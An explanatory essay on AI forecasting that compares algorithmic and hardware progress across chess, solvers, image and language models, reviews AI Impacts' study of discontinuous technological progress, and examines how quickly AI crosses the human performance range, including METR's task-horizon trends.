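A comparison between two versions of Stockfish worked better. Good home processors became about eight times faster at running the program between 2013 and 2021. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, better software was worth about five doublings of computing and better hardware about three. The algorithmic gain was therefore about 170% as large as the hardware gain, well above Grace's range.

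hippke's own conclusion was that computing explains 30% to 50% of the progress. Eight times as much computing had raised Stockfish 3 by 189 points, while Stockfish 13 was 379 points stronger on one rating list and 631 on another. But those gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they already measure software alone. The hardware gain comes on top of them, which lowers its share of the total to between 23% and 33%. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and hippke only assumed that the result would hold for longer ones.

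An earlier experiment, hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), slowed a modern program down instead. It found that Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level on a 486 home computer from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to beat him in 1997. At most, the better software was worth two to three orders of magnitude of computing, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. This probably overstates the software's contribution a little, because hippke did not reduce the memory to what a 1994 computer would have had.

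### What the headline averages over

Grace calculated the 50% to 100% figure from only some of the six domains. Chess, Go, physics simulation and one set of linear programming figures allowed progress to be split roughly between hardware and software. The satisfiability contests measured only software progress, the split for factoring was unclear, and machine learning had no split. In *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), AI Impacts repeated the figure "with low confidence" and acknowledged that it had not recently examined the topic carefully.

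Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources when costs and limits add up in simple proportion, as when a factory decides how much of each product to make. Mixed-integer programming is the harder version in which some answers must be whole numbers. The linear programming figures showed a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms and a 1,600-fold gain from hardware up to about 2004, so algorithms contributed about 110% as much as hardware. Algorithms contributed little more from 2004 to 2011.

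Koch and colleagues later made a much more careful comparison. They ran the best solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer, and took the fastest result from each group. Algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming. Measured in orders of magnitude, these gains are about 73% and 131% of the 20-fold gain from hardware. The first is within Grace's range and the second is above it.

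Hardware improved slowly by this measure, since a 20-fold gain in about 20 years is only about 16% a year. Old solvers can't use many of the features that make modern chips fast, such as extra cores. A slower hardware rate makes the same software gain larger by comparison, which is one reason algorithms tend to account for more of the progress in later tests than in Grace's analysis.

### Domains that people chose because they had improved

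Grace warned that people are more likely to report on algorithms that have improved quickly, and recommended relying more on competitions and on problems chosen in advance. This makes a large difference in the satisfiability data. One researcher's list of past successes includes a problem that took half an hour to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001, but he chose the problems to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware he used. In the contests, where organisers chose the problems beforehand, the gains were tens of percent a year.

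Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid this in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) by starting from 57 textbooks, in which they found 113 families of algorithms. A family contains all the methods for one task, such as sorting a list. They then used more than 1,100 research papers to trace the families' histories, and calculated for each improvement how many fewer steps the new method needs in the worst case.

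Nearly half the families had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone had replaced an exponential-time method with one whose running time grew much more slowly. Because the rates varied so much, their average is a poor guide to any particular algorithm.

The result also depended heavily on the size of the problem. Suppose a new method needs n log n steps where the old one needed n<sup>2</sup>. With a thousand items the new method is about 100 times faster, and with a million items it is about 50,000 times faster. This is what Sherry and Thompson found across the families:

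| Items in the problem | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only on problems with more than about a trillion items. So on problems of ordinary size, the typical textbook algorithm improved much less than the solvers and chess programs on Grace's list.

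But the study leaves out most of the kind of progress that Grace measured. It covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and it counts an improvement only if the worst case gets better. Modern satisfiability and mixed-integer solvers have become faster through many tricks that work on the problems people actually have, but they still take exponential time in the worst case, so Sherry and Thompson would record no progress. AI systems also rely on approximate methods without such guarantees, so solvers are probably a closer comparison to AI than the algorithms in the study.

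### Gains on hard problems

Solver gains varied greatly between problems. Koch and colleagues compared old software on an old computer with new software on a new one, and found total gains from 33-fold to about 44,000-fold on nine selected problems. Solvers split a problem into branches and rule out as many as they can. On one of the nine problems, the old solver examined 687,056 branches and the new one examined 915.

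Programs tended to improve most on hard problems. In the satisfiability contests, performance improved by 24% a year on problems that had first taken over 100 seconds, compared with 9% on those that had taken less than a second. Koch and colleagues cite a similar result for the mixed-integer solver CPLEX. Between 1997 and 2002 it became about 12 times faster overall, but 528 times faster on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Some of this is a selection effect, because a problem on which an old program did unusually badly is likely to show a large gain with almost any other program.

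The average speedup also has no clear value when the old program can't solve some of the problems. Of 240 problems in a 2017 benchmark, no old solver could solve 149, even with a full day on a modern computer, while the new solvers needed an average of 104 seconds. The 50-fold figure leaves these out. One could include them by assuming that the old solvers finished just as time ran out, but then the average gain on the benchmark depends on the time limit. It is 37-fold with a limit of one hour and 335-fold with a limit of 24 hours.

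Estimates of how much faster CPLEX became between 1991 and 2007 differ widely. Grace reported that its speed had roughly doubled every year, which would make it about 65,000 times faster over the period. That figure came from comparing each version with the next. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions, apparently on much the same problems, that found an average speedup of only 68-fold, or about 30% a year. The time limit in the direct comparison may explain the difference. The 1991 version could solve only 15% of the problems within the limit of about eight hours, and a direct comparison can't measure a greater speedup than the limit allows.

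The unsolved problems may matter most for AI, because forecasters want to know when computers will do things they can't yet do. A speed-up on tasks that old programs could already do doesn't measure that.

### Methods that need faster machines

Dividing progress between hardware and software assumes that each would have happened without the other. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested the two separately and together in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). They gave satisfiability solvers 200 problems and 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems the best solver in each group completed.

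| | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 93 | 195 |

The new computer alone added 20 solved problems and the new software alone added 33, but the two together added 122. More than half of the gain appeared only when a new solver ran on a new computer, so there is no correct way to assign that part to one or the other. The choice of problems may exaggerate this effect, because the set contains many problems of medium difficulty for solvers of around 2010, and these may have been out of reach for either improvement alone.

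Programmers also write software for the computers they have. AI Impacts' co-founder Paul Christiano made this point about chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He proposed two matches to measure the effect. The first, on old hardware, would measure how little computing a new program needs to beat an old one. The second, on modern hardware, would measure how much extra computing an old program needs to equal a new one. If the new program could win the first match with a hundredth of the computing, but the old program needed 10,000 times as much in the second, much of the apparent software progress would be adaptation to bigger computers.

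hippke's results point in that direction. Stockfish 8's advantage over older programs shrank on very slow computers. Leela Chess Zero, which chooses its moves with a neural network, suffered more. Engines of this type can beat conventional ones on modern hardware, but on a Pentium from the 1990s Leela needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to play equally well. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that neural networks had made Go programs much stronger mainly because new hardware had made the networks practical.

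Grace's report includes an early example from AI itself. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, when everyone else had about 25%. Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of network they used, wrote in an email that the method was old and credited a very efficient program for graphics chips, which let the team train the network in about a week and try various improvements. Comparing programs on the same modern computer would count the result as a software gain, although the team could not have achieved it on 1990s computers.

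If new methods often depend on faster computers, a slowdown in hardware would eventually slow progress in software too. A forecaster then can't just add a fixed rate of algorithmic progress to the trend in chip prices. The dependence varies between fields. Koch and colleagues found that advances in hardware had started to suit new methods for mixed-integer programming less well. Chip makers mostly add more cores, which help a solver examine many branches at once, while the best new methods leave fewer branches to examine.

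## Whether the ratio held for neural networks

Better algorithms have cut the computation that neural networks need for a given result by a factor of roughly two to six a year. Computing per dollar has grown by only about 49% a year, so the gain from algorithms is far above the range Grace found in 2013, which was 50% to 100% of hardware progress. But developers also spent more each year, and the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The gain from algorithms is 46% to 111% of that growth, close to Grace's range.

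### Matching AlexNet with less computation

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown made the comparison with hardware that Grace's report lacked, for image recognition. They measured how much computation it took to train a network to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures.

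They trained later designs from public code and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, a 44-fold reduction in total. The computation required had halved about every 16 months. Chips that doubled in efficiency every two years, the original rate of Moore's law, would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years. In orders of magnitude, the algorithmic gain was 158% as large as that hardware gain.

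The figure of 44 depends on some details of training. Smoothing the schedule that controls how quickly a network changes during training often raised the measured saving in compute two- to fourfold. AlexNet had already reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold. The choice of target mattered less, since the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate network, fell at almost the same rate, halving every 17 months.

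Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. A transformer matched a three-year-old translation system with 61 times less computation. The computation needed to reach AlphaGo Zero's level at Go fell eightfold in about a year, though this was the work of one research group and may not indicate a lasting trend.

Counting operations also leaves out some savings. In a public contest, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while better algorithms had cut the number of operations needed only about tenfold. Better chips, cheaper cloud services and programs that used the chips more fully also lowered the price.

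Hernandez and Brown thought their method missed the largest gains, because it starts counting only after somebody has achieved a result. They guessed that enlarging an earlier game-playing program to match AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. Comparing AlphaGo with its successors leaves out that saving.

### Dividing the credit for image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining old networks. They extended a dataset of 124 ImageNet models and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from the computation used, the number of training pictures and the year. If a newer network does better than an older one with the same computation and data, they attribute the difference to algorithms.

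By this method, the required computation halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 25 months, or from an eightfold to a 1.4-fold yearly gain.

They also estimated how much of the improvement between pairs of networks came from better algorithms, more computation and larger datasets. The answer depends on the order of the changes, since a better algorithm may help more after a network has more data. They therefore averaged over every possible order, a method that economists call Shapley values. Algorithms accounted for roughly 25% to 70% of the improvement, computation for 30% to 55%, and data for the rest. The algorithmic share was highest in the early years, at 71% between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, and fell to 25% between ResNeXt-101 and the later BiT-L.

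The rate of progress depends heavily on the target accuracy. In their equation, the computation needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the computation needed for 88% halves every 0.67 months, which would mean a gain of more than 200,000-fold in a year. The second rate is so high because the equation implies that early networks could hardly have reached 88% with any amount of computation. When a result has only just become possible, almost any measure of this kind will attribute most of the progress to algorithms.

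### Language models

Evidence on language models matters more to forecasters because these became the most general AI systems. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Each result measured how well a model predicted the next piece of text in passages from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

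The analysis starts from a formula for a model's prediction error, L:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that remains no matter how large the model is, and the other symbols are constants. The researchers let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, as if better methods had made the model and its dataset larger. The yearly increase that best fitted the data is their estimate of algorithmic progress.

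They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on results they had held back. In their preferred version, the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. The 95% interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, and pooling the ten best versions widened it to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

At this rate, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 would equal a 22,000-fold increase in computation. The computation developers used grew about a million-fold, so algorithms contributed about 72% as much as computation did, measured in orders of magnitude, which is well inside Grace's range. However, no comparison in the dataset showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and early researchers never trained their models at a scale where such a gain could appear.

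Comparisons of particular models attribute less of the progress to algorithms. Again averaging over different orders, the researchers attributed 5% to 40% of the improvement in prediction to algorithms. The share was about 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, because developers had greatly increased the computation they used. All these figures count better training text as algorithmic progress, since the method can't separate it from better use of the same text.

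### Combining many tests

A single test can rarely measure a decade of progress, because new models soon get nearly everything right. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D. A model should score 50% on a test when C equals D, and its score should rise along an S-shaped curve as C minus D increases.

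To find the effect of algorithms, they assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is the training computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within one generation differ in size but share the same methods and data, so differences in capability show what extra computation does on its own. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

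e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

This is about twice the 2024 estimate, but k was estimated from only four models per generation. The first two generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while the third implies 20-fold. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no gain to 50-fold a year. The researchers were more suspicious of the third generation, though they had no strong reason to exclude it.

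By the same figures, the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would have occurred without any increase in training computation. Algorithms therefore accounted for a little over half of the growth.

Some estimates are much higher. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how much less computation later models need to match an earlier one. A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. Developers had widely seen both as inefficient, using a lot of computation to make up for weak algorithms, which made them easy to match with less. Tadepalli (October 2026) found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of efficiency gains still differed by an order of magnitude.

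### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead removed innovations one at a time from small modern language models to see what difference each made. They could explain only a tiny part of the 22,000-fold gain. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the computation. The separate savings, including the one from moving to transformers, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together reduced computation only 7.9-fold compared with an older design.

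That older design was the LSTM, a kind of network that reads text one piece at a time and was common before transformers. When they trained both kinds at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a fairly high level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to the scale of 2023 training runs, about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, gives the following savings:

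- Replacing LSTMs with early transformers saved a factor of 352.
- Choosing a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training text saved a factor of 3.7. Developers had previously made models too large for the text they used, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, describes this as a single mistake that they corrected only in 2022.
- Everything else in the reconstruction saved a factor of 2.6.

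Together these come to about a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The estimate is still below 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and the researchers suggest that better data and many small innovations could explain the gap. Their largest network had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold saving relies on a long extrapolation. When the researchers varied the difference between the two trends by 25%, the first two innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

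At about 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a scale that researchers could easily reach long ago, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade. Hardware that doubles every two years improves 32-fold in the same time. That gives a ratio of 86%, which is within Grace's range. The 3,360-fold gain at large scale gives about 230%, so the ratio for language models can more than double depending on how much computation is held fixed. Christiano had suspected the same effect in chess.

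The answer also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains larger versions of a modern transformer every year without changing the design, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Its efficiency seems to rise by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but it is always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly gain over them is zero.

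This problem is worst for estimates that cover many years. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies compare new methods with those they used a few months earlier. The scale of training changes little in that time, so the problem would inflate the companies' own figures only slightly. Davidson asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

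### The price of running a model

All these studies measure training, but *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured what it costs to use a finished model. It combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how much text each model read and wrote during a test. The amount of text matters because recent models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per word is low.

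One study found that, among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of the fall came from competition between sellers. To exclude this, the study looked at models that anyone can download and run, which sellers can't mark up much. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, it attributed the remaining fall of about threefold a year to algorithms. That is roughly half to two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale.

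On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the price of running the best models on a test rose three- to 18-fold a year. About half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with this higher spending, so at a fixed price, scores would have risen about half as fast.

### Algorithms, chips and spending in common units

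To compare the three sources of progress in training, one can express each as a yearly multiplier on effective computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training computation in the largest models at about fivefold a year. Of this, cheaper chips supply 1.49-fold and spending 3.4-fold. If algorithms improve sixfold, the total is

6 × 1.49 × 3.4 ≈ 30-fold a year

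Each source's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The table does this for three estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share | Cheaper chips' share | Spending's share | Algorithms compared with chips | Algorithms compared with chips and spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) | 32% | 17% | 51% | 186% | 46% |
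| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 39% | 15% | 46% | 258% | 64% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 53% | 12% | 36% | 449% | 111% |

The periods don't match exactly, since the two lower estimates of algorithmic progress end in 2023 and the figure for chips begins that year. Still, cheaper chips have the smallest share in every row, and counting spending as hardware changes the ratio about fourfold.

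Hernandez and Brown's results show the same effect. Measured in doublings, algorithms gained 158% as much as Moore's law between 2012 and 2019. But in the six years to 2018, algorithms improved 25-fold while the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, so algorithms gained only 26% as many doublings as computation.

The right comparison depends on the forecast. Predicting what a fixed budget will buy requires counting only improvements in chips and algorithms, while predicting what the largest developers will build also requires counting growth in spending. Grace could largely ignore growth in budgets because her chess data came mostly from ordinary home computers. In AI, spending grew much faster than chips improved.

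The newest disclosures suggest that algorithms may have contributed more than the table shows. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Unlike outside researchers, both know how much computation Anthropic's models used.

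If outsiders have overestimated the computation used in recent training runs, they have also underestimated how fast algorithms improved. Given the rise in capability of 0.55 units a year and the k of 0.168 from the 2025 study, algorithms would have had to improve about 13-fold a year if training computation had only doubled each year, and about 26-fold if it had not grown at all. Both cases are illustrations, because Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used under 10<sup>26</sup> operations gives an upper limit, not a growth rate.

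Another difference is that the 2024 study of language models measures progress only in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan points out that prediction error after this stage does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Tests of capability reflect both stages. The 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues also leaves out these later methods, but it cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though such models cost more to run.

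Even a correct split would not show what would happen if spending stopped growing. Researchers need computation to find better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research computation<sup>0.45</sup>

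In this model, doubling the computation for experiments speeds up software progress by about 37% with the same researchers. The exponents are one proposal among several, but in any model of this kind, some of the gain credited to algorithms came from spending on computation. The same is true of transformers if most of their advantage appears only in large training runs.

### Forecasting with the 2013 ratio

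Grace's ratio correctly implied that algorithms would be too important to leave out of a forecast. It was also close to the actual ratio between algorithmic progress and the growth of all training computation. That was partly luck, because the ratio would have been wrong if budgets had grown much more slowly.

Anyone who applied the ratio to chip prices, the natural way to use it with AI Impacts' other work, would have greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. With the project's 2017 trend of 21% a year, the ratio implies that algorithms improve by 10% to 21% a year, or at most about sevenfold in a decade. Even the lowest estimate in the table is 2.1-fold a year, or about 1,700-fold in a decade.

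The error is just as clear in the time needed for a tenfold gain on a fixed budget. At the measured rates for chips and algorithms, that gain takes one to two years instead of six to eight. A small project that never scales up its training runs may gain less, since some of the best new methods save little at small scale.

Grace had warned of a bias towards fast-improving domains, which would make the ratio too high for software in general. For AI, however, the ratio was too low when algorithmic progress was compared with chip prices. AI attracted far more money and researchers than the problems she studied, and Hernandez and Brown thought this investment was probably important in keeping algorithmic progress so fast.

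## Whether progress comes in jumps

Extending a trend gives a good forecast only if the trend doesn't break. AI Impacts looked for breaks in 38 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Neither of the two AI trends it examined had a jump of even ten years' progress. AI progress has since sped up, but the best-known measure of it still shows no jump of that size. The project's finding that machines usually take decades to get from a beginner's level to that of the best people has held up less well.

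### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts began the search in 2015 and reported the main results in April 2020. According to its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), if advanced AI arrives in a jump, it will probably come sooner than predicted and cause larger shifts in power, and people will have less warning. AI Impacts therefore used the history of other technologies as a starting point for judging how likely a jump is.

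AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have caused a jump, many of them from answers to questions it had posted on Facebook and Quora, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For the cases it pursued, it looked for a measure with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean of seeds in a day.

The size of a jump is the number of years by which progress came early. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At that rate, a rise of 200 would take 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

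| | All | Robust only |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of more than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Jumps of more than 100 years | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a jump of more than 10 years | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| Trends with a jump of more than 100 years | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.

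### Nuclear weapons, penicillin and AlexNet

The clearest jump is in the power of explosives for their weight, compared with TNT. As Grace reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), this rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, which is a doubling every 500 years. The bombs of 1945 reached about 4,500. At the old rate, that would have taken

500 × log<sub>2</sub>(4,500 / 2) ≈ 5,600 years

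AI Impacts' own figure is about 7,000 years. Both calculations assume exponential growth. Assuming linear growth instead, the same bombs were about 3 million years early. The jump is enormous either way, but its size depends heavily on the assumed trend.

Whether progress comes in jumps also depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power, though AI Impacts had only weak evidence on cost.

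Penicillin was a famous advance, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases the drug treated, between 1916 and 2015. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. AI Impacts also looked briefly at the medical literature, where penicillin did not seem much more effective than the treatment it replaced, though it was much less unpleasant to take.

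AI Impacts did not count AlexNet as a jump either, although it is the usual example of a sudden advance in AI. AlexNet led the 2012 ImageNet contest by about ten percentage points, which would equal more than ten years of progress only if error rates had been falling by less than one point a year. AI Impacts found that they had been falling faster, and that AlexNet was only a few years ahead. The result was the same when it used the logarithm or inverse of the error rate.

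This is weak evidence that the trend was smooth, because the contest had run only twice before. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) used a longer series and found that the logarithm of the error rate fell roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, but with a discontinuity in 2012. The two findings are compatible, because in a field that improves quickly, a step that is obvious on a chart may be worth only a few years of progress.

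### What the count can tell a forecaster

The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies about a 2% chance of a jump in a given trend over 20 years. People had suggested these technologies because they seemed to have jumped, so AI Impacts treated its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. But most of the jumps came after 1800, and some trends go back thousands of years, so the rate for modern technology could be higher than the average.

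Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Many of the suggested technologies turned out not to have caused one, which at first made her think jumps were rare. The researchers then found many jumps where they hadn't been looking. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.

Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends had 4.6 jumps each on average, and the other 22 had 0.7. Designers can often push one feature very far by giving up others. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of its trend, but it lost money for years. The jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years if one assumes that ship sizes had been following a steeper,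 hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier data better.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend in how fast a short message could cross the Atlantic. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

Some jumps happened when a steadily improving technology became able to do a new task. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they did so in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners, and the record moved 351 years ahead of its previous trend. Grace thought that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump from the first intercontinental missiles. AI's economic effects might jump in the same way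 if its abilities improve steadily but a system is worth little until it can do a whole job.

The investigation provides little direct evidence about software. Its only AI trends were ImageNet and chess. Progress in chess was so smooth that a rating four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AI Impacts had considered Go a particularly important case to check, according to a list of its research projects quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, but the 2020 results do not include it.

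Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. This may be the most useful finding for forecasters. Record temperatures for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a 140-year jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress to follow, rather than assume the old rate will continue from the new level.

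### The argument that AI would pass people quickly

Even smooth progress could take machines past people quickly if the gap between ordinary and outstanding people is small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that it is. He placed the "village idiot" and Einstein very close together on a scale of intelligence that includes mice. Human brains differ very little from one another compared with how much they differ from other animals' brains, so it may take little extra engineering to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. On this view, AI would spend a long time below human level and then pass through the human range almost at once.

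Grace (2015) replied in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* with the record of game-playing programs. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two decades. She saw no reason a more general method should improve faster than these narrow ones.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also answers the argument from similar brains. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and make some people less able than others. Damaging a random part of a machine often makes it work worse, but this doesn't show that a better machine would be easy to build. People could differ widely in ability whether brains are easy or hard to improve. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't show that the human range is hard to cross. AI Impacts concluded that one can infer very little from the variation between people.

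Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the range faster than chess programs had. Against the 30 to 60 Elo points that a chess program gains from doubled hardware, she estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300:

- Brain size varies between people by about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations.
- Its correlation with intelligence is about one third, so a doubling should raise intelligence by about two standard deviations.
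- If intelligence explains half of the variation in chess skill, that is worth about 300 points.

At that rate, climbing the 1,500 points from a weak player to a world champion would take 5 doublings, compared with 25 to 50 for a chess program. Grace called each of the correlations problematic. The estimate also extrapolates from small differences between people to a brain twice the normal size.

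### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts measured more fields in October 2020. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found that progress from beginner to superhuman play took more than 30 years, and AI Impacts found a similar time for English draughts. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) covers a fast-moving strategy video game. Image recognition, covered in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), was the exception.

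| Field | Starting level | Final level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | World champion | About 40 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The ImageNet result matters because it is the only one in the table that doesn't come from a game. However, an untrained person already recognises most objects, so the gap between untrained and trained people may have been unusually small. Programs had taken more than 14 years to reach the untrained level.

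Starting dates are often uncertain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question, found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so there was no record of when those programs passed an average person.

Long-run averages can also hide rapid progress near the top of the range. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found Grace's evidence convincing overall, but noted that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating the world's best in about six months. Anyone who cared only about the top of the range would have had very little warning.

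These times are also a poor guide to the future because they depend on how quickly computing grew. Suppose crossing the human range in some field takes 20 doublings of computation. When training compute doubled every two years, as it did before 2012, that would have taken 40 years. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent years, it would take less than nine. The range is equally wide in both cases, so the decades AI Impacts found reflect the slow growth of computing as well as the width of the range.

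### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Much of the recent evidence comes from METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% success. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon of the best models grew smoothly from 2019 to 2025, doubling every 196 days.

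A jump of more than ten years is almost impossible on a trend this steep. Ten years of doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 400,000, so the next model after one that could do one-hour tasks would have to do tasks that take 200 working years. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges better than AI, where a jump of a single year could matter a great deal.

Even jumps equal to a year of progress are hard to find. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled thinking that much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, progress was somewhat faster than before, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days that year, but there were no very large jumps.

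The largest surprise came in February 2026. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about eight months, so by AI Impacts' method it came less than six months early. METR's tests included few tasks that long, and the 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even a horizon of 66 hours would have come less than two years early.

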